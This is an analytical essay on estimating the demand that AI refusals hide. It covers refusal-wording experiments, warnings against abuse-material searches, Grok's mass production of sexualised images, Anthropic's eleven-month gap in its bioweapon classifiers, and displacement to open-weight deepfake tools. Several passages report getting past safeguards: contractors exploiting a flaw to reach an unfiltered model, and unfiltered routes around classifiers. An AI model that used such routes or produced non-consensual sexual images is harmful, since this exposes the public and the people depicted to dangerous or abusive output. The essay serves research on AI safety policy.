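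Even a perfect record of users' later attempts would not measure latent demand, because it would include only people who chose to ask a system known for refusing.

The method also fails where refusals are most consistent. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the predicted chance of refusal was above 90%. Because there were so few comparable answers, the estimated loss of 24.5 points had an interval 23 points wide, and Kireyev left the model out of the main results. A company that reliably blocks requests for help with pathogens would have even fewer comparable answers, and a company whose filter applies a fixed threshold to the prompt would have none.

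The prompts Jordan re-sent show that current models still vary somewhat, but those prompts did not come from the collections of harmful requests. They may be enough to study the separate problem of how people react when a model wrongly refuses a harmless question.

### Changing the wording and not the decision

A company could create the missing variation in refusals by answering some dangerous requests at random, but answering even 1% of 10,000 requests for toxin recipes would mean providing a recipe 100 times. It would also be most dangerous to answer the users whose reactions the company most wants to observe.

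Randomising the wording is much safer, because the system refuses everyone. One group might get a single sentence, another an explanation, and a third a warning that repeated attempts lead to a ban. In Kireyev's November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo sample, short refusals were associated with a drop of 16.6 points and long ones with a drop of 9.6, which suggests that the way a system refuses matters. The model set the length of each refusal, though, so the prompts that got short refusals may have been different.

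Two experiments assigned the wording at random, but they measured opinions rather than behavior. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to imagine a harmless or malicious reason for a question and then rate the reply. A vague answer with no usable detail provoked less than half as much dissatisfaction as a flat refusal. People playing a malicious role reacted more negatively to refusals than people playing a harmless one. This is consistent with determined users pushing harder after a refusal, but people who are only pretending to be malicious have nothing to lose by stopping.

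In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 replies. Explaining a refusal made them more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. The explanations concerned missing or conflicting information, so the finding may not apply to refusals on safety grounds. If it does, an experiment that shows each user one refusal could overstate the benefit of an explanation for someone who has already had ten refusals.

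### Warnings about illegal searches

The best evidence on what people do after a warning comes from efforts to deter searches for child sexual abuse material. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a fake website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for abuse material. When 474 men aged 18 to 30 tried to visit the site, the researchers randomly sent some straight to the landing page and showed the others one of three warnings. Three quarters of the unwarned men tried to enter, compared with 35–47% of those who saw a warning.

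More than half of the warned men turned back, but judging by the unwarned group, about a quarter would have done so anyway. The warnings therefore deterred roughly 28 to 40 men in every 100, at least from that site on that occasion.

Pornhub's warnings in the United Kingdom provide far more data but no such comparison. From early 2021, the site showed a warning when someone searched for terms it associated with child abuse material. In March 2022 it added a chatbot that directed people to a counselling service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.4 million warnings. In a year of detailed records, about 2.2 million sessions had at least one warning, and almost 82% of those had only one. The report calls these single-warning sessions the "desist" group.

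That label is too strong, because many people might have made only one such search even without a warning, and the researchers had no data from before the warnings began. The "sessions" also depend on a cookie stored on one device, so someone who searched once in a private window and once more the next day could be counted as two people who had both stopped. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have concluded that Pornhub didn't have the material and looked elsewhere.

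Changes over time provide somewhat better evidence. The share of UK searches that triggered a warning was 0.101% in July 2021, before the chatbot was introduced, and 0.080% in July 2022, while it was running. The share was 0.088% in July 2023, while the chatbot was switched off. This pattern is consistent with the chatbot having a modest effect beyond that of the warning. But the site also changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before the last measurement, and a comparison of three Julys can't rule out other causes.

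In 5,637 sessions at the other extreme, about 0.3% of those with a warning, repeated warnings appeared to make no difference. These users made few searches that did not trigger a warning. They would barely affect an average over 2.2 million sessions, though they may include the people the project most needed to reach.

Google's experience suggests that changing a warning has a smaller effect than introducing one. In February 2025, the company replaced a message about reporting illegal material with one about the consequences of searching for it and where to get help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared how users' further searches for such material changed in countries that switched messages and in those that didn't. The new message reduced these searches within the same session by 3.8 percentage points. Google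 had shown the old warning for years, so this figure measures only the additional effect of the new one, and it doesn't cover later sessions.

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of wording on Ahmia, a search engine for sites on the anonymous Tor network. For 70 days, Ahmia rotated nine warning messages, showing a random mixture on every tenth day. On the random days, 12.2% of warnings with a neutral message led to a click on a link to help. A message about the harm to children raised the odds of a click by 76%. But the share of searches that triggered a warning did not differ detectably between messages, or between the campaign and the 70 days before it.

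Wording may still have a deterrent effect. The estimate for the whole campaign is compatible with anything from a 25% fall in the odds of a banned search to a 13% rise. Ahmia keeps no record of individual users, so the researchers couldn't see whether the same person searched again. If Monday's message put somebody off for a week, the drop would have appeared in the results for the messages shown from Tuesday onwards.

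An AI company could avoid the last two problems by assigning each account one wording and keeping it for months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 14% to 12% in the share of accounts that retry, it would need about 4,400 accounts for each wording. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.8% in the share that show persistent behaviour would take about 35,000 accounts for each wording.

Such an experiment can establish the minimum amount of interest that stern refusals hide. If 20% of accounts retried after a mild refusal and 12% after a stern one, then at least 8% of the accounts in the stern group did not retry but would have after the milder wording. The company would not know whether those users had lost interest or gone elsewhere. Some might have stayed and disguised their requests, especially if the warning mentioned monitoring. To look for disguised requests, reviewers would have to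 read a random sample of unflagged conversations from both groups, without knowing which wording each account had seen.

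## Learning from periods when safeguards were absent or relaxed

Varying the wording of a refusal can reveal some of the interest that refusals hide, but the system still refuses everyone in the experiment. To see what people ask for when nothing stops them, an analyst needs data from a period without the safeguard. Such periods sometimes occur because a safeguard accidentally stops working or a company launches a product without one.

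In the winter of 2025–26, safeguards were absent or relaxed in two notable cases. Users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs, and Grok posted millions of sexualised images within days. During the same months, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were not running on the conversations of about 50,000 contractors, and the company had not noticed. Staff later checked and found no clear misuse. It may be true that a great many people want sexual deepfakes and almost nobody wants a bioweapon, but these two episodes are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

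### Comparing before and after

A before-and-after study needs a baseline count from before the safeguards changed, the exact date of the change, and a comparison series. The comparison series is a count that the change did not affect but that other causes, such as holidays or user growth, would have affected. The analyst also has to check that the detector recognised dangerous requests equally well in both periods.

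Suppose a software fault turns off a provider's filter for toxin questions in one country for two weeks. The numbers below are invented.

| Toxin requests | Two weeks before | During the fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the fault | 400 | 700 | 1.75 |
| Similar country, filter still on | 800 | 1,000 | 1.25 |

Requests rose by 75% where the filter was off, but they also rose by 25% where it was on, perhaps because exams were approaching. Without the fault, the first country would probably have had about 500 requests, so the fault added about 200. Economists call this approach difference-in-differences, though they often compare absolute changes instead of percentage changes. Umbach and colleagues used it in their study of Google's warnings. The method assumes that requests would have changed at the same rate in both countries without the fault, which an analyst can partly check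 by looking at earlier months.

The detection check is often the hardest part, because the counts of dangerous requests may come from the safeguard itself. A filter that is off blocks nothing and so records nothing, and a retrained one, like Fable 5's, may block less even if users ask the same things. Analysts can address this by keeping the conversations and later running the same version of one detector over both periods. The comparison may still be skewed, because answered conversations tend to run longer than refused ones and so give the detector more text. Applying the detector only to the first message of each conversation removes this difference.

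Companies also tend to tighten their safeguards after a scandal, when interest is near its peak and would probably have declined anyway. Anyone who simply compares usage before and after the change would then attribute the whole decline to the safeguard.

How much a lapse reveals also depends on who knows about it. If the lapse goes unnoticed, people who expect a refusal will continue to stay away, and the count will cover only those who were already using the service. Publicity will bring in some of the missing people, but also others who had never thought of asking until they heard about the lapse. A provider that plans to relax a filter on a milder subject could reduce this second problem by relaxing it for a random half of its accounts, without an announcement. Providers can't do this when a lapse is accidental, and the Grok episode was extremely public.

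### Grok's image editing on X

The Independent reported that on 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People could ask Grok's account to remove a woman's clothes or put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a 14-fold increase.

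These totals cover images of every kind. To estimate how many were sexual, the three *New York Times* journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model identified images containing women, the other classified images as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection. The journalists conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

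The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports findings from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group says Grok posted 4.6 million images over 11 days, starting on 29 December. In a random sample of 20,000, it classified 12,995 images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. In 101 of them, the person appeared to be a child, which scales up to about 23,000.

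With a sample this large, random error in the 65% is about 0.7 percentage points either way. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images, and random error alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Definitions affect the estimates much more than random error does. The Center counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. TechSpot (2026) reports a higher estimate, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

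All three estimates describe the surge, so without a matching figure for the weeks before it, nobody can say exactly how much the number of sexualised images rose. The minimum is a nearly sixfold increase, from 311,762 to 1.8 million, which assumes that every earlier image was a sexualised image of a woman. If only 5% were, the increase would be about 115-fold.

### Existing demand and created demand

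Some people had certainly wanted such images already and only lacked the means to make them. Conger and colleagues mention Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. But these numbers don't necessarily show that huge numbers of people had always wanted such images, because within three days at X, the tool also became much easier to use, a celebrity with a vast audience advertised it, and people began to see what others had made with it.

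The effects of the new feature and Musk's post can be separated very roughly by date. The Center's total includes two days that the journalists' total does not, 29 and 30 December, when the feature was available but Musk had not yet posted. If both totals count the same thing, and "more than 4.4 million" means less than 4.5 million, Grok posted between about 120,000 and 220,000 images on those two days. Subtracting those images from the 311,762 leaves the output of the previous week.

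| Period | Images per day |
|---|---|
| 22–28 December, before the feature | 13,000–27,000 |
| 29–30 December, feature available | 61,000–111,000 |
| 31 December–8 January, after Musk's post | 489,000–500,000 |

On these figures, output rose two- to ninefold when the feature arrived and another four- to eightfold after Musk's post. Ease of use and publicity both seem to have mattered. Their effects can be separated only roughly, because word of the feature would have spread somewhat without Musk, and New Year's Eve is not a typical day for posting pictures.

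Imitation could have produced much of the later growth. Every image that Grok posted was also a demonstration, and bikini requests soon became a running joke on X. If each image prompts an average of *m* further requests, and each of those produces an image that prompts *m* more, then one spontaneous request leads to a total of

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

images, as long as *m* is below 1. An *m* of 0.5 doubles the total, while an *m* of 0.93 multiplies it by 14. Imitation alone could therefore explain an increase as large as the one on X, with no change in the number of people who thought of the idea by themselves. Nobody has published an estimate of *m*. The company might get one by comparing X with Grok's private app, where users do not see each other's pictures, if the same editing tool was available in both.

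A comparison series would also help, but X's own traffic would be a poor choice. X's head of product wrote on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. More visitors would mean more images even if the average visitor was no more interested in making them than before. But the images may have attracted the visitors, so adjusting for traffic could remove part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure. The number of images people made with other companies' tools over the same holiday would be a better comparison, unless Grok drew many of those users away.

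Whether an estimate should include created demand depends on the decision it will inform. A company considering launching a tool like this one, which was free, on a public feed, and needed only a one-line request, should include the demand that the launch would create. But we cannot tell from the January figures how many people wanted these images in November, and scaling nine days of a craze up to a full year would probably give far too high a number. The figures are an even worse guide to demand for toxin recipes, which people are unlikely to request in public for fun.

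The counts also measure images rather than users. A total of 4.4 million images could have come from 880,000 users making five each or from 88,000 making 50 each. The counts don't measure consent either, so a picture like Musk's, which he had requested, could count as sexualised just as a picture of an unwilling stranger would. They also leave out private use, because the Center's sample came from images that Grok had posted publicly on X, as MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) notes.

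### After the restrictions

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues, or on 9 January according to The Independent. Conger and colleagues write that the number of images then fell significantly, but they give no figure. Futurism (2026) points out that paying users could still undress people, and that the web version of Grok continued to do it for free.

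On 14 January, X added technical limits on edits that undress real people. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in images.

The fall in images has several possible explanations. Many users had lost free access, some may have moved to the app or website, and people were probably tiring of the joke. Several governments had also opened investigations, which may have deterred some users.

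Unlike on most services, people on X made their requests in public posts, so an analyst could still narrow down the possible reasons for a fall in images. A daily count of posts asking Grok to undress someone, from late December to the end of January, would show attempts whether or not Grok complied. If the number of images fell but requests held steady, the restrictions were blocking images that people still wanted. If both fell together, people had been deterred, lost interest or gone elsewhere.

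Such a count would have to use posts collected at the time, since material disappears. According to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, the Center found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January. Anyone who started collecting then would have missed about seven in ten of them. The figure measures how much of the material had gone from the site, not whether demand had changed.

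### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic disclosed its own lapse in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The lapse affected the company's human feedback platforms, where people working through outside vendors talk to its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms until April 2026. It also reports that about 50,000 people had access, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and that they generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of some 2,660 each.

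A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have alerted reviewers, so the usual records would have shown no dangerous requests, whatever the contractors typed. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. This is the right way to count attempts after a lapse because it applies the same detector to the whole period and doesn't depend on whether the model answered.

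The check provides only the "before" data for a before-and-after study, because the platforms had never had the filters. Repeating it on the months after April 2026 would provide the rest.

Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and nearly all of them had an innocent explanation.

| Source of the transcript | Flagged as high risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find weaknesses) | 378 |
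| Everything else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Removing staff and testers left 62 flagged transcripts, and an analyst who treated every flag as an attempt would have counted 19 times as many. Anthropic's staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find what the company calls a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, which could have served either research or a weapon. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap in safeguards raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short.

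The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point of this review. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could have repeatedly asked for help with weapons without standing out. Reviewers found nothing concerning in the 30 transcripts they checked out of 378, but at 95% confidence, up to about 34 of the rest could be concerning.

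Anthropic also admits to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the main worry. If someone claimed to have bypassed the classifiers, Zvi would think there was a good chance they had found a route the classifiers didn't cover, not a jailbreak. Such routes would also distort estimates of demand, because a provider would treat some unfiltered traffic as filtered. Sending the same test prompts through every route into the model would expose at least some of the uncovered routes.

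### What zero cases can rule out

Finding no cases among 50,000 people does not mean that the rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could be. Suppose that each person independently has a chance *p* of seeking help with a weapon, and that the review would catch everyone who did. The chance of finding nobody among *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

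e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the same rule that applied to reviewers who find nothing in a sample of low-scoring conversations. For 50,000 people, it gives an upper limit of 6 per 100,000. If the true rate were any higher, the review would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nobody. The true rate could be far below this limit.

If the review catches only a share *s* of the people who seek such help, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *s*).

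| Share of cases the review catches | Upper limit per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 20% | 30 |
| 10% | 60 |

A case counts only if Sonnet 5 flags it and a person then recognises it. If Sonnet 5 flagged 80% of cases and staff recognised 60% of those, the review would catch 48%, and the limit would be about 12.5 per 100,000. Anthropic could measure both shares by planting disguised requests among the transcripts.

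The number of people may also need adjusting. If 10,000 of the 50,000 could only rate fixed sets of answers and had no chance to ask for anything, the upper limit with a perfect review would rise from 6 to 7.5 per 100,000. The dual-use conversations matter more. If five of the 50,000 people had one such conversation each, and all five really wanted a weapon, the upper limit would be about 21 per 100,000 and the lower limit would rise from zero to about 4.

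The relevant sample size is the 50,000 people rather than the 133 million exchanges, because one contractor's 2,660 exchanges are not independent tests of whether people want weapons. A person with no interest in weapons will send thousands of harmless messages, which together provide evidence about only one person. Dividing three by 133 million gives a limit of about 2 per 100 million exchanges, which is misleadingly reassuring.

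### Why contractors cannot stand for the public

Even a perfect review would have measured demand only among people at work. The contractors were doing assigned tasks on a platform owned by the company paying them, and most probably assumed that someone could read what they wrote. A person who wanted to make a toxin would have had good reason to use a private account under a false name instead. The contractors are also unlikely to have known that the filters were off, since Anthropic had overlooked the gap, and anyone who expected a block had little reason to try. The gap affected only the blocking classifiers, so any refusals trained into the models would still have discouraged people.

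For these reasons, the contractors' rate probably underestimates the public's. However, weak screening could have made it an overestimate. Anthropic writes that many vendors had no checks that could stop even the less capable attackers it plans for, and someone might have applied for the job to get unfiltered access.

The Next Web describes a separate incident in which a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without its biological filters. This shows that they wanted access to stronger models, but people may want that for many reasons besides weapons.

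CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists among its customers who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) begin in December 2025, so the period it covers overlaps with the last months of the contractor gap. These cases don't prove that customers are more dangerous than contractors. If a service with 50 million users had 20 people seeking biological weapons, the rate would be 0.04 per 100,000. At that rate, 50,000 contractors would be expected to include 0.02 such people, so finding none would be almost certain even if contractors were no different from customers.

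The contractor result is also consistent with a lot of dangerous demand. If the limit of 6 per 100,000 did apply to the public, a service with 100 million users could have up to 6,000 people who would seek such help. A sample of 50,000 people is too small to show whether the true number is 6,000 or 60, a difference that matters a great deal for a harm as serious as a pandemic.

### How many people a rare event requires

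The rarer the behaviour, the more people an analyst has to observe. The numbers in the table are correct only if the review catches every case, and they double if it catches half.

| True rate | People needed to expect one case | People needed for a 95% chance of at least one case | People needed to estimate the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |
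| 1 in a million | 1 million | 3 million | 96 million |

The last column is based on the standard error, which is about 1/√*k* of the estimate when there are *k* independent cases. Keeping the error within 20% at 95% confidence therefore takes about 96 cases, however many people that requires.

Detecting a change also requires many users. Suppose that one user in a million asks for help with a pathogen while the filter is on, and two in a million would ask if it were off. An analyst would need about 24 million people in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling. A major provider may well have that many users, but few accidental lapses are likely to affect so many of them. Anthropic's lapse lasted eleven months and covered 50,000 people. At the filter-off rate of two in a million, ten lapses of that size would produce an average of one case in total.

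## Tracing displacement to other models and tools

After a refusal, a person can retry on the same service, ask another company's model, turn to an open-weight model or a source other than AI, such as a forum, or give up. The provider's log may show the retries, but the other responses look the same because the requests stop. The provider therefore can't tell from the log whether the safeguard ended the person's attempt to get help or the person went elsewhere, where there may be other safeguards or none.

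| Response | What the refusing provider sees | Data that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up | No further attempts | A panel that follows the same people across services |
| Retrying | More attempts, if it can link the accounts and recognise the requests | The provider's own logs |
| Moving to another provider | No further attempts | Services that offer several companies' models under one account; browsing panels |
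| Moving to an open-weight model or a non-AI source | No further attempts | Download counts, search records and public request forums |

Kireyev's method records whether a user writes again in the same conversation, so it can't distinguish people who gave up from people who left for another service. A service that offers models from many companies could record when a customer sends a refused prompt to a second model, but published usage figures are usually totals for each model, which can't show who switched. Download counts don't show what a model was downloaded for or how many people used the copy.

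Surveys can at least show how easily people could move to another assistant. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 adult users of AI assistants in the United States about how they choose between platforms and divide tasks among them. Someone who already uses two assistants can switch in seconds. But having a second assistant doesn't mean that the person would turn to it after the first refused, and people are unlikely to report in a survey where they took a question about toxins.

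One person may also retry twice, try another chatbot and then give up. An analyst who counted each step would count that person more than once. Classifying people by where they last made the request within, say, 30 days of the first refusal avoids this double counting.

### A model of where risky prompts go

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimates how refusals affect people's choice of model, using data from LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models that the site picks at random, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names.

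Economists can fit a discrete choice model to such votes. The model assumes that people pick the option they value most, with some random variation, so if replies with a certain feature win more often, it assigns that feature a higher value. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from the same site, then called Chatbot Arena. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for normal answers. They won 4% of the time against a normal answer.

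Kireyev and Vitorino's model covers two choices: whether to make a safe or a risky prompt, and which language model is likely to give the best response, allowing for the chance that it refuses. A simplified version shows how the second choice works:

value of asking model *j* = (1 − *r*ⱼ) × *v*ⱼ

*r*ⱼ is the chance that model *j* refuses, and *v*ⱼ is the value of its answer. A refusal and not asking are both worth zero. In the standard logit formula, the share of people who choose an option is *e* to the power of its value, divided by the sum of that quantity over all options. All the numbers in the table are invented, including the assumed values of 2 for an answer from a proprietary model and 1 for an answer from a weaker open one.

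| Rules for risky prompts | Choose proprietary model | Choose open model | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model refuses | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Only the proprietary model refuses, 80% of the time | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Both refuse 80% of the time | 40% | 33% | 27% |

In the second row, most people accept a worse answer to avoid a likely refusal. Kireyev and Vitorino find this kind of division in the market, where proprietary models give better responses and have larger market shares but refuse more, which lets weaker open models compete for risky prompts.

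Applying the same rules to every model removes that advantage. In the third row, fewer people ask than in the second row, but more of those who do ask choose the proprietary model. Proprietary models already lead on safe prompts, so regaining risky ones would increase their share of the whole market. Kireyev and Vitorino therefore warn that uniform rules could make the market more concentrated. A regulator might still accept greater concentration if the rules prevented enough dangerous requests, although nobody can impose rules on copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

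The table's estimate of displacement depends on an assumption in the logit formula. When the proprietary model becomes strict, 38 people in every 100 leave it, of whom 28 move to the open model and ten stop asking. The formula divides them in proportion to the shares those two options already had (24 to 9). Someone determined to make a weapon would presumably be much less likely to stop than this split implies.

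A more flexible model can allow for such differences. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) also uses LMArena votes, but to study quality and style instead of refusals. Its model lets tastes vary between users and prompts. Such a model would still need data with enough determined users to show how they differ from everyone else.

Choosing between two replies is also much easier than switching services. An LMArena voter sees the refusal and the alternative side by side, and doesn't have to open an account, pay or install anything. An ordinary user sees only the refusal and has to guess whether another model would do better. Caoui notes that the site has no switching costs and attracts researchers, engineers and other keen early users. The votes show fairly clearly that people prefer an answer to a refusal, but they don't show how many would go elsewhere to get one.

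It is also uncertain whether refused users take one question elsewhere or all of their usage. Caoui calculates results for two extremes, one in which people choose the best model for every prompt and one in which they commit to a single company. In the first case, a refused user takes only the dangerous question elsewhere and keeps using the original chatbot for everything else. A provider that measured displacement by counting inactive accounts would miss this. In the second case, the user either stays or moves all their usage to another company. Caoui cites research finding that most firms send the vast majority of their usage to one model, but a person with one dangerous question can try several free chatbots in a few minutes.

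Whether a refused user gains by switching models depends on how the next model responds to the same request. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compares models on biology research using 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set share the same framing but differ in biological risk. A provider could use similar sets to find out which of its refused requests other models would answer. Open-weight models would not necessarily answer the most, because some of them refuse more biology questions than some closed models do.

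### After a deepfake site closed

Evidence of displacement is easier to find for sexual deepfakes than for weapons, because people request and share deepfakes on public forums. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later, the Mr. Deepfakes forum shut down, and its operators said a critical service provider had withdrawn. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other sites. They name only 4chan, an anonymous message board, and call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

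They used a method called synthetic control. No single section of a pornography forum is likely to match the deepfake section closely enough to serve as the comparison series, so the researchers combined several:

expected posts in week *t* = *w*₁*X*₁ₜ + *w*₂*X*₂ₜ + …

Each *X* is the number of posts that week in a section devoted to other pornography. The weights *w* are non-negative and add up to one. The researchers chose them so that the weighted sum matched the number of posts in the deepfake section as closely as possible before the events. They then kept the weights fixed and compared the actual number of posts with the expected number.

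For example, suppose the deepfake section had 100 posts a week and two other sections had 80 and 130. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the other sections give 48 + 52 = 100. If those sections later grow to 90 and 150 posts, the expected number for the deepfake section becomes 54 + 60 = 114. If it actually has 180 posts, the estimated effect is 66 extra posts, rather than the full increase of 80.

To find out how often a gap might arise by chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it were the target. They ranked the sections by how much worse the fit became after the events. If the deepfake section ranks first of ten, the *p*-value is 1/10, because a section picked at random would rank first one time in ten. The table gives the average weekly gap over the 23 weeks after the House vote.

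| Site and section | Outcome | Weekly gap | Rank | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
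| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The 4chan increase is the largest, at about a third of the board's average weekly posts, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than for the other four results that ranked first. The test had only ten sections to rank, so its *p*-value could not fall below 0.100, however large the effect. An attack or fault had also taken 4chan offline from 14 April until 25 April, three days before the House vote. If people with unanswered requests returned faster than other users, part of the gap could be recovery from the outage.

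The extra posts also far outnumber the extra requests, because the 3,294 posts include replies and the request board averaged about 12 posts per thread. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from the board and judged that 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. If the new threads were typical, there were about 280 a week, and about 240 of them began with such a request. The true number of requests may be higher, because people also make them inside existing threads.

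The results for Website A are statistically stronger but harder to attribute to the closure. Posts began to diverge from the expected number in mid-March, weeks before Mr. Deepfakes closed. Some users may have anticipated the law, and a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act fell on 16 March. The researchers repeated the analysis from that date and found a similar gap of 763 posts a week, but this can't show which event, if any, caused the gap.

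The increase also seems too large for displacement alone to explain. Mr. Deepfakes had 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week, whereas Website A gained 737 a week. Over 23 weeks, Website A also gained more than 2,500 newly active contributors, exceeding the 1,880 that Mr. Deepfakes had in its lifetime. The contributor comparison is imperfect because someone who returns after two months without posting counts as newly active again, and people who had only watched videos on Mr. Deepfakes may have started posting. Even so, better tools or publicity about the law probably explain some of the growth.

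On Website B, posts in the AI-generated section fell slightly until mid-June and then rose sharply. A study that stopped after a month would have missed the increase. Some of the increase may have come from relabelling, since users choose their own tags. Posts under "celebrities" fell over the same period, though the drop was not statistically significant. The law also covers real intimate images, so it could have reduced posting in some of the comparison sections, which would make growth in the deepfake sections look larger than it was.

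Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between sites instead of suppressing it. They have good evidence that the law and the closure did not reduce deepfakes on these three sites in the following months. Their evidence that users of Mr. Deepfakes moved there is weaker, because the study did not follow individuals. The study also cannot show what share of the lost activity moved.

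Earlier closures also suggest that such communities move easily. Mr. Deepfakes opened about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that the forum had more than 90,000 subscribers and that many moved to the new site. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a similar case from the same year, when two large US sites for sex advertisements closed after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased on sites outside US jurisdiction. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe the wider research on bans as mixed, because some bans reduced activity on the original platform while others were followed by migration.

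### Supply of unrestricted tools

Users refused by one model can move to another tool only if one is available. Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology that help people make, find, share or profit from sexual deepfakes, including AI models, app stores, search engines and payment processors. Nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, are the easiest to use. One of the first, DeepNude, had more than 95,000 active users in 2019. Newer apps need only one photograph and a few minutes, so someone refused by a mainstream chatbot can use one without knowing how to run a model.

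*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined which tools people were using on the same 4chan request board between 27 January and 8 March 2026, and found 24,105 sexual deepfakes. A commercial detector attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family of models and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, both of which anyone can download. Data collection began about two weeks after X restricted Grok, but the study has no count from before the restrictions, so it cannot show whether Grok's users had moved to 4chan.

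Removing a model from one website does little to limit access once other people have copies. Cui and colleagues found an archive that specialises in models removed from other sites, where 63% of the models had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded.

Most people on the board didn't run these models themselves. They posted a photograph and waited for one of a small group of skilled users to produce the image. The most prolific of these users made 780 of the items in the study, about 3% of the total. Refused users can therefore turn to open-weight models even if they lack the skill or hardware to run one. Download counts are also a poor measure of demand, since one download can serve hundreds of requests.

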